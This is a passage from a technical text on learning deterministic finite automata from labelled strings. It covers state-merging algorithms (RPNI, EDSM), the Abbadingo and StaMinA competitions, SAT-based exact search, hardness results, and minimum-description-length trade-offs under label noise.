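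Choosing those 298 strings this way requires knowing the target. Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues complain in *A Framework for the Competitive Evaluation of Model Inference Techniques* that characteristic samples tend to be vast, while a software engineer usually has only a small subset of a program's possible traces.

A learner also can't check from the data whether its sample is characteristic. The five parity strings fit both parity and the earlier rule with an exception for strings beginning with twenty 1s, so RPNI returns parity whichever rule produced the labels.

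The guarantee depends heavily on short strings, because the access strings are short and RPNI makes its first decisions near the root of the tree. When all the labelled strings are long, the states near the root have no labels. Folding can then expose a wrong merge only by bringing together states with conflicting labels much deeper in the tree. Branches there are sparse and often have no counterpart, so RPNI finds no conflict and accepts wrong merges.

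Soubki and Heinz (2023) saw this effect in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, which covered 1,140 regular languages. The training strings all had at least 20 symbols. Increasing their number from 1,000 to 100,000 raised mean accuracy across three merging algorithms only from 0.585 to 0.655, where guessing gives 0.5. Soubki and Heinz concluded that even the large sets did not contain characteristic samples. Adding fewer than 1,000 shorter strings improved the accuracy of RPNI and its successor EDSM by nearly 15 percentage points.

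Researchers are still extending the idea to other machines, such as symbolic automata, whose transitions have conditions instead of single symbols. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) proves that polynomial characteristic samples exist for a merging algorithm that learns these automata.

### Merging where the evidence is strongest

RPNI went wrong on 10111 because it kept a merge that no label supported. It tries merges in a fixed order and treats a merge that passed a hundred comparisons the same as one that faced none. Lang and colleagues describe the effect of a bad merge as snowballing, because each merge constrains later ones and an incorrect merge adds incorrect constraints.

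Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which Rodney Price developed for the Abbadingo One competition, uses the data to choose the order of merges. It scores a merge by carrying out the folding and counting the labels that match. Each set of labelled states that become one adds the number of labels minus one, since there is no earlier label to compare the first with. An unlabelled state adds nothing, and any conflict between labels rules the merge out. The algorithm performs the merge with the highest score, then rescores the remaining candidates.

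On the sample where RPNI failed, EDSM first promotes state 1, which conflicts with ε. This leaves three blue states, 0, 10 and 11. The scores of the possible merges then change as follows.

| Merge | Score at first | After merging 0 with ε | After merging 11 with ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with ε | 3 | done | done |
| 11 with ε | 1 | 1 | done |
| 10 with ε | 0 | 0 | conflict |
| 10 with 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

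At first, the labels give no reason to prefer either merge for 10. EDSM leaves this choice until last, and by then it has correctly merged 11 with ε, which closes the loop between Even and Odd. The string 10111 now runs through known states and ends at a labelled one, so the wrong merge for 10 produces a conflict, and the correct merge gives the parity machine.

Price supported the method with a calculation. Suppose each compared label has probability p of exposing a wrong merge, independently of the others. A merge that passes t comparisons is then valid with probability c = 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, and m such merges are all valid with probability cᵐ. A machine with n states and an alphabet of a symbols has na transitions. Of these, n − 1 lead to newly promoted states and the rest come from merges, so m is at most n(a − 1) + 1. For parity this gives three merges, as in the run above.

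With 64 states, two symbols and p = ½, there are at most 65 merges. The probability that all 65 are valid is above 0.93 if each passes ten comparisons, but only about 0.13 if each passes five. These figures are rough because the comparisons are not independent, but they show why a small drop in evidence per merge can make the whole machine wrong.

EDSM needs many candidate merges to choose from. Lang and colleagues' reference version scores every pair of states, which is slow. A faster version, called blue-fringe, considers only pairs of a red and a blue state, as RPNI does. Hugues Juillé, another competitor, found that a good rule is to promote any blue state that conflicts with every red state before doing any more merging, which adds the promoted state's children to the candidates.

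Juillé's rule, which gives promotion priority over merging, had a median error of 0.4% on 100 test problems. When Lang and colleagues reversed the priority, so that the program promoted only when it could not merge, the error rose to 39%.

### The Abbadingo One competition

Lang and Pearlmutter organised the Abbadingo One competition to encourage methods that could handle larger machines and sparser data. Much of the earlier experimental work had used tiny targets, and the largest machine in one popular test suite had five states. The organisers posted sixteen problems online and offered prizes of $1,024.

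The targets had about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states. To make each one, the organisers drew a random graph with two outgoing transitions per state, kept the part that the start state could reach, and tossed a coin to decide whether each state was accepting. They drew the training strings without repetition from all binary strings up to a fixed length, which was 15 symbols for the smallest targets.

Each size had four training sets, from density IV (the most data) to density I (the least). The organisers set these amounts between two limits. The upper limit was roughly the amount at which the Trakhtenbrot–Barzdin algorithm already worked. The lower limit came from counting the possible machines, as in the Occam bound. It is the number of labelled strings at which there are as many possible labellings as possible targets, which is 542 for 64 states.

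A solution had to label 1,800 new strings with at least 99% accuracy. The server reported only whether a submission had passed, so nobody could improve a program by watching its test score. The table gives the number of training strings and the method that first solved each problem.

| Target states | Density IV (practice) | Density III | Density II | Density I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,456 | 3,478: beam search | 2,499: beam search | 1,521: EDSM with search |
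| 128 | 13,894 | 10,723: beam search | 7,553: beam search | 4,382: unsolved |
| 256 | 36,992 | 28,413: EDSM | 19,834: EDSM | 11,255: unsolved |
| 512 | 115,000 | 87,500: EDSM | 60,000: EDSM | 32,500: unsolved |

Juillé solved the first four problems with a parallel beam search, which follows many sequences of merges at once. This required too much computation for the larger targets, and progress stopped until Price found EDSM, which quickly solved the remaining problems at densities II and III. Juillé then solved the smallest density I problem by adding a search over EDSM's first few decisions. Price and Juillé shared the victory. The other three density I problems were still unsolved when Lang and colleagues published the results.

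Price's calculation fits this pattern. For the 64-state targets, the best-supported first merge scored 19 at density III, 13 at density II and only 5 at density I. Juillé's success at density I also fits, since searching over the first decisions can recover from an early mistake.

After the competition, Lang and colleagues generated 100 new problems for each combination of size and density. With 512 states at density II, the median error was about 45% for Trakhtenbrot–Barzdin and 0.04% for EDSM. At density I, both did little better than guessing at every size. For 64 states, EDSM's median error jumps from 0.4% at density II to nearly 50% at density I, as one would expect if one early mistake leads to many others.

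In another experiment, they ran the reference and blue-fringe versions of EDSM on 1,000 problems between densities I and II. The reference version solved 379 and blue-fringe solved 311. When they ran both and kept the smaller DFA for each problem, they solved 423. Both DFAs fit the training sample perfectly, so training accuracy could not be used to choose between them. The targets were random and of limited size, so the result does not show that smaller is better for every source of data. But running several merging orders and keeping the smallest result takes little extra work.

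### StaMinA and models of software

Abbadingo's random machines are not much like software. A program may respond to dozens of events but allow only a few of them in any one state, and some states, such as a main menu, have far more connections than others. Walkinshaw and colleagues designed a later competition, StaMinA (State Machine Inference Approaches), around these features. It had 100 targets of about 50 states each, with alphabets of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 symbols. For each target, competitors received 100%, 50%, 25% or 12.5% of a full training set.

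The organisers also had to change the sampling. With a large alphabet, a target rejects nearly every random string, so a machine that rejects everything could reach 99% accuracy. They generated positive strings by random walks through the target. They scored the answers by a balanced rate, the harmonic mean of the share of positive strings accepted and the share of negative strings rejected, which is 0 for a machine that rejects everything.

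The winning program was DFASAT, written by Heule and Verwer. Their paper *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers* compares its average scores with those of EDSM. Each cell below gives the EDSM score first and the DFASAT score second.

| Alphabet size | 100% of the data | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.52 / 0.59 |
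| 10 | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.51 / 0.95 | 0.50 / 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.97 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.65 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.97 | 0.52 / 0.95 |

Much of the improvement came from a different inductive bias. Heule and Verwer assumed that a program's states differ mainly in which events they allow. Their tool, DFASAT, favours merging states whose positive strings continue with the same symbols, and it forbids any merge that would let positive strings continue from a red state with a new symbol. EDSM has no such rule, so it can merge states that allow quite different events as long as no labels conflict. Once merging has made the problem small enough, DFASAT passes the rest to an exact solver.

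The bias helps least when the alphabet has only two symbols, because most states then allow the same events and the assumption provides little information. In that case, DFASAT reaches only 0.75 on the sparsest data. Heule and Verwer also note that the sets for small alphabets contained more duplicate strings, so part of the difference between the rows comes from the data.

On sparse data, DFASAT often found hundreds of good machines for one problem, but none reached 99% accuracy. Heule and Verwer added random variation to the merging, collected about 100 small machines and accepted a string if at least 10% of them accepted it. This vote solved several problems that no single machine had solved. The best threshold was about 50% for alphabets of two symbols, but only 1% for one problem with fifty symbols. Voting improved accuracy but made the learned rule harder to understand, because a single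 DFA that reproduced the vote could need far more states than any of the individual machines.

Walkinshaw, Lambeau and colleagues (2012), in *STAMINA*, report that many of the submitted techniques, not only DFASAT, improved substantially on the baseline. However, a high score in this format doesn't show that a learner has identified the target language exactly. Pieters (2025), in *Testing The Performance Of Minimal Models Trained On Sparse Data*, a bachelor's thesis, used StaMinA's sampling method with small targets and searched for the smallest consistent DFAs. Of 84 learned machines with a perfect test score, 11 recognised a different language from the target. The random walks used for sampling tend to stop early, so long strings that would expose a difference are rare in both the training and the test data.

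### Choosing a method

RPNI is the best choice when we can choose which strings to label, for example by running a program on our own inputs. We can then include all the short strings, and RPNI's guarantee ensures that a sufficient sample exists. EDSM has no comparable guarantee, as Soubki and Heinz note. The proof for RPNI relies on a fixed order of merging, but EDSM's order depends on the data, so an additional string can change which states it compares. Lang and colleagues concede that an adversary can defeat EDSM.

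The experiments favour EDSM when the strings were not chosen to suit RPNI. EDSM in Abbadingo One handled much sparser data than Trakhtenbrot–Barzdin, and it performed best of the three merging algorithms that Soubki and Heinz tested. If we know something about the source of the strings, as Heule and Verwer did, we can build that knowledge into the score.

FlexFringe, an open-source program that grew out of DFASAT, makes such changes easy. According to *FlexFringe* (2022), a user can add a new scoring function with a single file. The program includes RPNI, EDSM and methods for probabilistic automata such as ALERGIA, which uses a statistical test to decide whether to merge states. FlexFringe's version of RPNI differs from the 1992 original because it uses a score to choose between pairs that are equally far from the start state, so its results do not apply exactly to the original algorithm.

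RPNI and EDSM perform any merge that causes no conflict if nothing better is available, even one with a score of zero. Merges with little evidence often produce convoluted models, so FlexFringe can leave states that too few strings reach, known as sinks, unmerged. Those parts of the tree then record the sample without generalising to other strings.

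## Finding the smallest consistent automaton

State merging never undoes a merge it has kept, so it can miss the smallest consistent DFA. On the sample with 10111, RPNI returned a three-state DFA although the two-state parity machine fits. An exact method has to find a DFA with the fewest possible states and establish that no smaller one fits, which can take far more computation than merging.

### How hard the problem is

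Theorists usually state the problem as a yes-or-no question. Given a labelled sample and a number n, does some DFA with at most n states fit the sample? A learner that can answer this can find the smallest size by trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Checking a proposed DFA is easy, because we only have to run it on every string in the sample, but finding one may be hard. Heule and Verwer note that Gold proved the problem NP-complete in 1978. It has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

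Gold's result is about the worst case as n grows. For any fixed n we can try every n-state machine, which is easy for two states but infeasible by this method for ten. Some samples also make the problem easy. RPNI is fast and correct when its sample is characteristic, and the Trakhtenbrot–Barzdin algorithm is fast when the sample contains every string up to a given length. But Dana Angluin showed in 1978 that the problem is NP-complete again if even a small fixed fraction of the strings up to that length have no label.

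Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that even approximating the smallest consistent DFA is hard, in work published in full in 1993. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA with at most n² states, or n³ or any other fixed power of n, when the smallest has n states. This holds even when the alphabet has only two symbols, and even if the algorithm may return a regular expression instead of a DFA.

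Pitt and Warmuth's theorem does not rule out efficient learning. The Occam bound allows a hypothesis to grow with the sample as long as it grows more slowly. An algorithm that always returned an automaton with at most n²·√m states for m strings would be enough, and the theorem does not rule out such an algorithm.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant ruled it out in 1989 under a different assumption, that certain encryption schemes are secure. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Kearns and Valiant showed that a fairly small DFA with the key built in can decrypt single bits if the encrypted message is written in a suitable, repetitive form. An eavesdropper could encrypt many bits herself, which would give her a labelled sample for this DFA. If she had an efficient learner, its hypothesis would decrypt other people's messages.

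This argument holds whatever form the hypothesis takes. A learner that returned a DFA, a neural network or any other fast program would still break the encryption, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. The obstacle is computing time rather than a lack of examples.

In all these hardness results, an adversary can choose the target and the examples. In 1992 Kevin Lang, who later co-organised Abbadingo One, found in experiments that a merging algorithm could approximately learn random DFAs from sparse, randomly chosen strings. His experiments are weak evidence about machines that people design, but they explain how EDSM could learn 512-state targets almost perfectly without contradicting the theory. The hardness results also don't apply to a learner that can choose its own questions. Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987 learns any DFA in polynomial time if it can ask for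 the label of any string and have its hypotheses checked against the target.

### Merging as graph colouring

In 1997 François Coste and Jacques Nicolas restated the exact problem as graph colouring. Each state of the prefix tree is a node, and each colour stands for one state of the DFA we want. Giving two tree states the same colour means merging them. If one node is positive and another negative, a line joins them to show that they must not share a colour. We look for a colouring with as few colours as possible.

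Ordinary graph colouring is not quite enough. In the earlier one-letter sample, with 11 positive and 1111 negative, the tree has five states, and only 11 and 1111 have conflicting labels. Two colours are therefore enough for an ordinary colouring, yet no two-state DFA fits the sample. We need another rule, which corresponds to folding. If two tree states have the same colour, their children on the same symbol must also have the same colour.

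With this rule, the example takes three colours. The states ε, 1 and 11 each get their own colour, 111 gets the colour of ε, and 1111 gets the colour of 1. The resulting machine cycles through three states.

Heule and Verwer translate the colouring problem into Boolean satisfiability (SAT) in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*. A SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses. Each clause joins some variables, or their negations, with "or", and the task is to choose values for the variables that make every clause true. SAT is also NP-complete, but modern solvers handle many practical problems very well. The translation for k colours uses these variables.

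| Variable | Meaning when true |
|---|---|
| x(v, i) | tree state v has colour i |
| y(a, i, j) | reading symbol a in colour i leads to colour j |
| z(i) | colour i is accepting |

The main clauses are as follows.

| Clause | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| x(v, 1) or … or x(v, k) | every tree state v | v has a colour |
| not x(v, i), or z(i) | every positive v | the colour of v accepts |
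| not x(v, i), or not z(i) | every negative v | the colour of v rejects |
| not x(u, i), or not x(v, j), or y(a, i, j) | every v that its parent u reaches on a | the colours of u and v fix a transition |
| not y(a, i, h), or not y(a, i, j) | every pair of different colours h and j | a colour has at most one next colour on a |

The fourth and fifth rows together enforce the rule about children. If two parents share a colour but their children on a have different colours, the fourth row creates two transitions on a from the parents' colour, which the fifth row forbids.

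The y variables also keep the formula small, because they let the number of clauses grow in proportion to the tree's size. Without them, we would have to compare every pair of tree states, and the number of clauses would grow with the square of the tree's size. For ten colours and a tree of 10,000 states, the y variables reduce the formula from roughly ten billion clauses to roughly a million.

### Parity as a list of clauses

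For the seven-string parity sample, four clauses are enough to rule out a single state. With only one colour, the first row of the table requires x(ε, 1) and x(1, 1) to be true. The string ε is positive and the string 1 is negative, which adds two more clauses:

- not x(ε, 1), or z(1)
- not x(1, 1), or not z(1)

The first of these makes z(1) true and the second makes it false, so no assignment works.

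With two colours there are 24 variables and 49 clauses. The names of the colours do not matter, so we can give colour 1 to ε. The clauses then force everything else:

1. The string ε is positive, so z(1) is true and colour 1 accepts.
2. The string 1 is negative, so it cannot have colour 1. It gets colour 2, and z(2) is false.
3. The other positive strings, 0, 00 and 11, cannot have colour 2, so they get colour 1. The other negative strings, 01 and 10, get colour 2.
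4. The tree leads from ε to 0 on the symbol 0, and both have colour 1, so y(0, 1, 1) is true. In the same way, the step from ε to 1 makes y(1, 1, 2) true, the step from 1 to 10 makes y(0, 2, 2) true, and the step from 1 to 11 makes y(1, 2, 1) true.

These four y variables are the transitions of the parity machine. The tree's other two steps, from 0 to 00 and from 0 to 01, agree with them, so every clause is true.

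### Searching upwards from a lower bound

To find the smallest DFA, Heule and Verwer start with a few colours and add one each time the solver shows that the formula has no solution. The first formula with a solution gives a smallest consistent DFA, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. In a bachelor's thesis, Chirov (2025) tries binary search on the number of states instead.

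The failures tend to take the most time. If no solution exists with ten colours, the solver may have to refute each attempted colouring once for each of the 3,628,800 ways of naming the colours. Heule and Verwer reduce this repetition by first finding a clique, a set of tree states in which no two can merge. Each member needs its own colour, so we can fix those colours in advance. The size of the clique is also a lower bound on the number of states in the automaton, so the search can start there.

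In the one-letter example, ε, 1 and 11 form a clique once we count the conflicts that folding reveals, so the search starts at three colours and succeeds immediately. Finding the largest clique is itself NP-complete, but a quick greedy search is usually good enough because any clique gives a valid bound. The program DFA-Inductor removes the remaining repetition by requiring the DFA's states to be numbered in the order that a breadth-first search from the start state reaches them, so each machine has only one numbering.

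Large samples need another step, because the formula grows with the tree. For the StaMinA problems, Heule and Verwer's translation of the full tree would have had hundreds of millions of clauses, while solvers of the time could handle a few million. DFASAT therefore merges states first and passes only the rest to the solver. Early merges have the most evidence, and each merge spreads the remaining examples over more states, so it makes sense to switch to exact search when little evidence is left for each merge. The red states in the merged part also form a clique, because no two of them can merge, so no separate search for a clique is needed.

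The answer is then the smallest DFA that contains the part already merged, which may be much larger than the smallest consistent DFA. The StaMinA targets had about 50 states, but on some problems the merged part alone had about 130. Heule and Verwer also stopped the solver after five minutes. Formulas with a solution took between a few seconds and five minutes, but showing that a formula had no solution could take up to an hour. DFASAT's results in that competition are therefore evidence for combining merging with search, not for the smallest consistent DFA itself.

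### What solvers can handle

Heule and Verwer first tested the exact method on a standard collection of random problems, concentrating on those with 16 to 21 states. On a Pentium 4, their SAT solver and two search methods based on EDSM solved every problem within about five minutes. The EDSM searches were faster on average, but the SAT solver was faster on the hardest problems. The solver needed extra clauses that follow logically from the others. These made the formula about four times as long but helped the solver detect conflicts early.

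Dell'Erba and colleagues report more recent times for their tool, DFAMiner. They generated 100 problems for each target size N, with 50N random strings over two symbols, and allowed 1,200 seconds per problem. The table compares DFA-Inductor with the faster of DFAMiner's two versions on the larger targets. Averages near 1,200 seconds mean most runs reached the limit.

| Target states | DFA-Inductor: average seconds | Solved | DFAMiner: average seconds | Solved |
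|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 51 | 100% | 18 | 100% |
| 12 | 400 | 96% | 144 | 100% |
| 13 | 850 | 74% | 390 | 99% |
| 14 | 1,126 | 19% | 810 | 76% |
| 15 | 1,183 | 6% | 1,060 | 37% |
| 16 | 1,188 | 1% | 1,168 | 4% |

Before the solver starts, DFAMiner builds one compact automaton for the positive strings and another for the negative strings. Together they are about a third of the size of the prefix tree, which makes the tool about three times as fast. But each additional state in the automaton being sought multiplies the time by roughly three, so the speedup lets DFAMiner find automata with about one more state in the same time.

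A solver on a Pentium 4 could handle 21 states while newer tools have trouble with 15, because the two collections contain different samples and the number of states is only one source of difficulty. In the older collection, the clique's size was within about five of the number of states in the answer, so the solver had few sizes to rule out.

The number of strings may have little effect on how hard it is to find the smallest DFA. In the largest parity-game case that Dell'Erba and colleagues studied, the sample contained about 43 billion labelled strings, but the smallest DFA separating the positive strings from the negative ones has nine states. With compact automata and a specially designed formula, generating the strings took more effort than finding the DFA.

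In *DeepDFA*, Umili and Capobianco (2024) ran DFA-Inductor on a laptop to compare it with their own neural method. For random targets with a nominal size of 10 states, it took 42 seconds with two symbols and 129 seconds with three. For 20 states, it took 245 and 857 seconds, and at 30 states it ran out of memory. The true targets were often smaller than their nominal sizes, since both methods found DFAs of about 14 states for the 20-state targets with two symbols.

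An exact solver also has to fit every label. When Umili and Capobianco flipped 1% of the training labels, DFA-Inductor ran out of memory even on the 10-state targets, because it had to find an automaton that reproduced the errors.

### Does the smallest machine predict best?

In Umili and Capobianco's tests, whenever DFA-Inductor finished on clean data, the DFA it found had 100% accuracy on test strings of length 90, although the training strings had at most 30 symbols. However, the targets were small random machines, so a preference for few states suited them.

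With too few examples, the smallest consistent DFA can be wrong even if it is unique. Suppose the target accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three, which takes three states. Among the seven strings of length at most 2, the positive examples are ε, 0 and 00, and the negative examples are 1, 01, 10 and 11. The only two-state DFA that fits all seven accepts exactly the strings without a 1. On random strings of length 50 it is wrong about a third of the time, because it rejects nearly all of them while the target accepts about a third.

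Adding 111 as a positive example rules out every two-state machine, but six three-state machines then fit, and a solver will return whichever it finds first. Adding 101 as a negative example and 1101 as a positive one leaves only the target of the six. So as the sample grows from seven strings to ten, the learner goes from a unique wrong answer to six tied candidates to the right rule.

We can use the solver to detect such ties. After it returns a DFA, we add a clause that forbids that machine and run the solver again at the same size. If there is no other solution, the smallest consistent DFA is unique. If the solver finds a second machine that recognises a different language, there is a string of at most 2n − 2 symbols that the two machines classify differently, and labelling that string rules out one of them. This is a good way to choose which strings to label when labels are limited.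 It does not protect against the first kind of error, where the sample has not yet ruled out a machine that is too small.

In the bachelor's thesis *A theoretical analysis of optimal and heuristic methods for DFA learning*, Radu (2025) points out that adding data never reduces the size of the smallest consistent DFA. That size also cannot exceed the target's, because the target fits every correctly labelled sample. As data is added, the DFA found by exact search therefore approaches the target's size from below, and it is certain to be wrong while it is smaller than the target.

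A merging algorithm can be right in such a case because it fails to find the smallest machine. Suppose the target for the sample with 10111 had been RPNI's three-state machine. The labels would have been the same, so RPNI would have been right, and exact search would have returned parity and been wrong. Radu uses this kind of case to show that exact search does not always need less data than merging.

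The Abbadingo organisers gave a lower limit of 542 strings for 64 states, below which there are too few examples to identify the target. With 500 strings, each labelling would fit more than four trillion targets on average, and even a perfect search could only pick one of them. The sparsest 64-state problem had nearly three times as many strings as the limit, so the data probably contained enough information, which is consistent with Juillé's success on it.

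The best-known experimental evidence against choosing the smallest hypothesis comes from decision trees, which classify an example by asking a series of questions about its features. In 1994 Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani used a massively parallel computer to construct every decision tree that fitted a given training set, so they could compare size with accuracy on new examples without missing any trees. On many of their problems, the smallest consistent trees were less accurate on average than slightly larger ones.

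This can happen, as in the multiple-of-three example, when the true rule needs a larger tree than the smallest one that fits. All the smallest trees are then wrong, while some larger ones may be right or nearly right. The result is consistent with the Occam bound, which only guarantees a limit on error. Murphy and Pazzani studied decision trees on a limited set of problems, so their averages do not carry over directly to DFAs. Their results still show that we cannot assume the smallest hypothesis has an advantage, even when we can find it.

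For software, we have a more specific reason to doubt that the smallest DFA is the best model. Heule and Verwer observe that both EDSM and a search for the smallest DFA often merge states that allow entirely different events. The negative strings rarely prevent this, because most of them differ only slightly from correct behaviour. The resulting DFA accepts many sequences that the program would not allow. A slightly larger DFA that keeps such states separate would be a better model.

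### When exact search is worth its cost

Exact search is a good choice when the labels are reliable and we expect the target to have at most about a dozen states. The search then takes minutes at most, and it avoids errors like the one RPNI made on 10111. It is most useful when labels are hard to get, since the solver can also find the strings whose labels would decide between equally small automata.

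An exact solver is also the right tool when the goal is to find the minimum number of states. Dell'Erba and colleagues wanted to know how small an automaton for parity games can be, and a merging algorithm can only give an upper limit. If a solver shows that no DFA with eight states fits the sample, the target needs at least nine, however sparse the sample is. This lower limit may be useful even when the nine-state DFA the solver finds predicts poorly.

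For targets with dozens or hundreds of states, merging is usually the only practical way to begin. When the evidence for further merges becomes weak, we can run a solver on what remains, as DFASAT does, but the result may not be the smallest automaton. If even a few labels are wrong, more computing time will not help, because an exact fit is the wrong goal.

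## Allowing errors: size against fit

Real labels often contain mistakes, for example because someone misreads a log or a test fails for a reason unrelated to the program under study. If each of 1,000 labels has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about two in a billion. A learner that must be consistent with every label will reproduce the mistakes along with the rule.

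### What one false label does

Suppose someone mislabels 00 as negative in the seven-string parity sample. RPNI's first merge, of 0 with ε, makes 00 end in the accepting start state. This conflicts with the label, so RPNI undoes the correct merge and keeps 0 as a separate state. It finishes with a three-state machine that fits all seven labels but is right only half the time on random strings of 50 symbols. An exact solver would not find parity either, because no two-state machine fits these labels.

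Collecting more data of the same quality does not help. The number of false labels grows in proportion to the sample, and the automaton needs extra states to separate the mislabelled strings from their neighbours. The smallest consistent DFA therefore keeps growing even if the target has only two states, and the Occam bound no longer guarantees low error.

### Paying for exceptions

A learner can instead accept some errors and charge for them. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, credits to Jorma Rissanen, sets the charge in bits. We choose the hypothesis H that minimises

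L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data once we know the hypothesis.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same list of m strings, and the sender must transmit the strings' labels. The sender describes a DFA and then lists the strings that the DFA gets wrong. The receiver runs the DFA on every string and flips the labels of the exceptions.

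There are at most n²ⁿ·2ⁿ DFAs with n states over {0, 1}, the same count that went into the Occam bound. Stating one of them takes the logarithm of that number to base 2:

L(H) = n(2 log₂ n + 1).

The number of exceptions k can be anything from 0 to m, so it takes log₂(m + 1) bits. The k exceptions can then be any k of the m strings, which takes the logarithm of the number of choices:

L(D|H) = log₂(m + 1) + log₂ C(m, k).

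Suppose we have 1,000 labelled strings, a four-state DFA fits all but 20 of them, and a DFA that fits every label needs 60 states.

| | 4 states, 20 exceptions | 60 states, no exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The automaton | 20 bits | 769 bits |
| The number of exceptions | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Which strings they are | 138 bits | 0 bits |
| Total | 168 bits | 779 bits |

MDL selects the four-state machine by a wide margin. Encoding the 20 labels it gets wrong takes about 37 bits per label in the larger machine, but about 7 in a list of exceptions. Both machines compress the data, since sending the labels one by one would take 1,000 bits.

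The formula leaves out the few bits needed to state n. A standard code for whole numbers takes 5 bits for 4 and 11 bits for 60, so including them would widen the gap slightly. In *The Power and Perils of MDL*, Adriaans and Vitányi number the states so that the accepting ones come last, and their code takes 26 bits for four states and about 734 for sixty. Changing the encoding changes the totals, as with any measure of simplicity, but not which automaton is chosen here.

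### Where the preference flips

If we hold the error-free machine at 60 states and let the four-state machine make more errors, the totals change as follows.

| Exceptions to the 4-state DFA | Total bits | Cheaper than 779? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | yes |
| 20 | 168 | yes |
| 50 | 312 | yes |
| 100 | 494 | yes |
| 200 | 747 | yes |
| 216 | 778 | yes |
| 217 | 780 | no |

The small machine can be wrong on more than a fifth of the strings before the larger one scores better on size and fit combined. But if 217 errors came from random noise, a 60-state machine could almost never store them all. If a 60-state machine did fit every label, the exceptions would probably follow a rule of their own.

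The preference also flips if the error-free machine is small enough. With 20 exceptions, the break-even point lies between 17 states (166 bits in total) and 18 (178 bits). A machine with at most 17 states can almost never fit data with 20 random errors exactly. There are about 2¹³⁸ ways to place 20 errors among 1,000 strings, but DFAs of that size recognise fewer than 2¹¹² languages, so they can match fewer than one arrangement in ten million.

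The trade-off is closer for smaller changes, such as adding a fifth state. The extra state adds about 8 bits, and removing one of the 20 exceptions saves between 5 and 6, so the state is worth adding only if it removes at least two exceptions.

With very little data, the true rule may not give the shortest description. On the seven parity strings with 00 mislabelled, the parity machine with one exception takes 12 bits. A single rejecting state with three exceptions takes 9, so MDL selects it. With all fifteen strings of up to three symbols, and 00 still mislabelled, parity with one exception takes 14 bits, the single state takes 18, and any machine that fits every label takes at least 16. MDL then selects parity and identifies 00 as the exception.

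A merging algorithm can use the same sum. When a merge brings conflicting labels together, the merged state takes the majority label and the other strings become exceptions. The algorithm keeps the merge if the total falls. In a 60-state machine with no exceptions, removing one state saves about 16 bits. One exception adds 10 bits and two add 19 in total, so the algorithm would accept one exception to remove a state, but not two. An exact solver can make the same trade-off if we let it violate label clauses for a penalty, although the search becomes harder.

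### Bits as prior probabilities

MDL has a Bayesian reading. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a hypothesis after we see the data is proportional to P(H)·P(D|H), its prior probability times the probability it gives the data. Maximising this product is the same as minimising

−log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H).

The best code uses about −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so the two terms are code lengths. Adriaans (2007), in *Learning as Data Compression*, gives this derivation and concludes that the MDL hypothesis is the most probable one. Vitányi and Li (1999), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, examine the relationship in detail.

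Conversely, any code for hypotheses implies a prior, as *A General Objective for Inductive Inference* points out. Our DFA code gives each four-state machine a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, before the small adjustment for stating n. The code for exceptions also corresponds to a probability model. Suppose each label is wrong with the same unknown probability, and every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Then the chance of a particular set of k errors among m strings is 1/((m + 1)·C(m, k)), and its negative logarithm is exactly our L(D|H).

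Stolcke and Omohundro built a merging algorithm on this idea in *Hidden Markov Model Induction by Bayesian Model Merging*. The algorithm starts from the most specific model of the training strings and merges states, using the posterior probability to choose each merge and to decide when to stop. In *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars by Bayesian Model Merging* (1994), they extended the approach to grammars learned from positive strings alone.

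### The price of complexity

Machine learning usually writes the same trade-off as

loss + λ × complexity,

where the loss measures errors on the training data and λ sets the price of complexity. The penalty on the size of a network's weights, a later subject, has this form too. If we measure both terms in bits, MDL corresponds to λ = 1.

If the loss is instead a count of errors, the right λ depends on the noise. Suppose that each label is wrong with a known probability q. A wrong label then takes log₂((1 − q)/q) bits more than a correct one. With 2% noise this is 5.6 bits, so minimising the total code length is the same as minimising

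errors + 0.18 × L(H),

because 1/5.6 is about 0.18. With 20% noise, an error costs only 2 bits and λ rises to 0.5. Noisier labels are weaker evidence, so a machine should need more of them to justify an extra state.

If λ is too low, the learner adds states that only store noise. At λ = 0, all consistent machines score equally, including the prefix tree. If λ is too high, the learner drops real parts of the rule because they account for too few examples, and in the extreme it returns a one-state machine that gives every string the same label.

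In the example with 1,000 strings, the four-state machine beats the 60-state one when λ is above 0.027. If half the strings are positive, it also beats a one-state machine with 500 errors as long as λ is below about 25. Closer competitors narrow this range. A three-state machine with 60 errors, if one exists, beats the four-state machine when λ is above 5.3. If adding a fifth state happens to get two of the exceptions right, the five-state machine beats the four-state one when λ is below 0.24, which includes the theoretical value of 0.18.

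The theoretical value also assumes that we have the right model of the noise. Adriaans says in a footnote that this assumption can be crucial for both Bayesian and MDL methods, and that this is why methods based on the VC dimension penalise complexity much more heavily.

### Setting λ on held-out data

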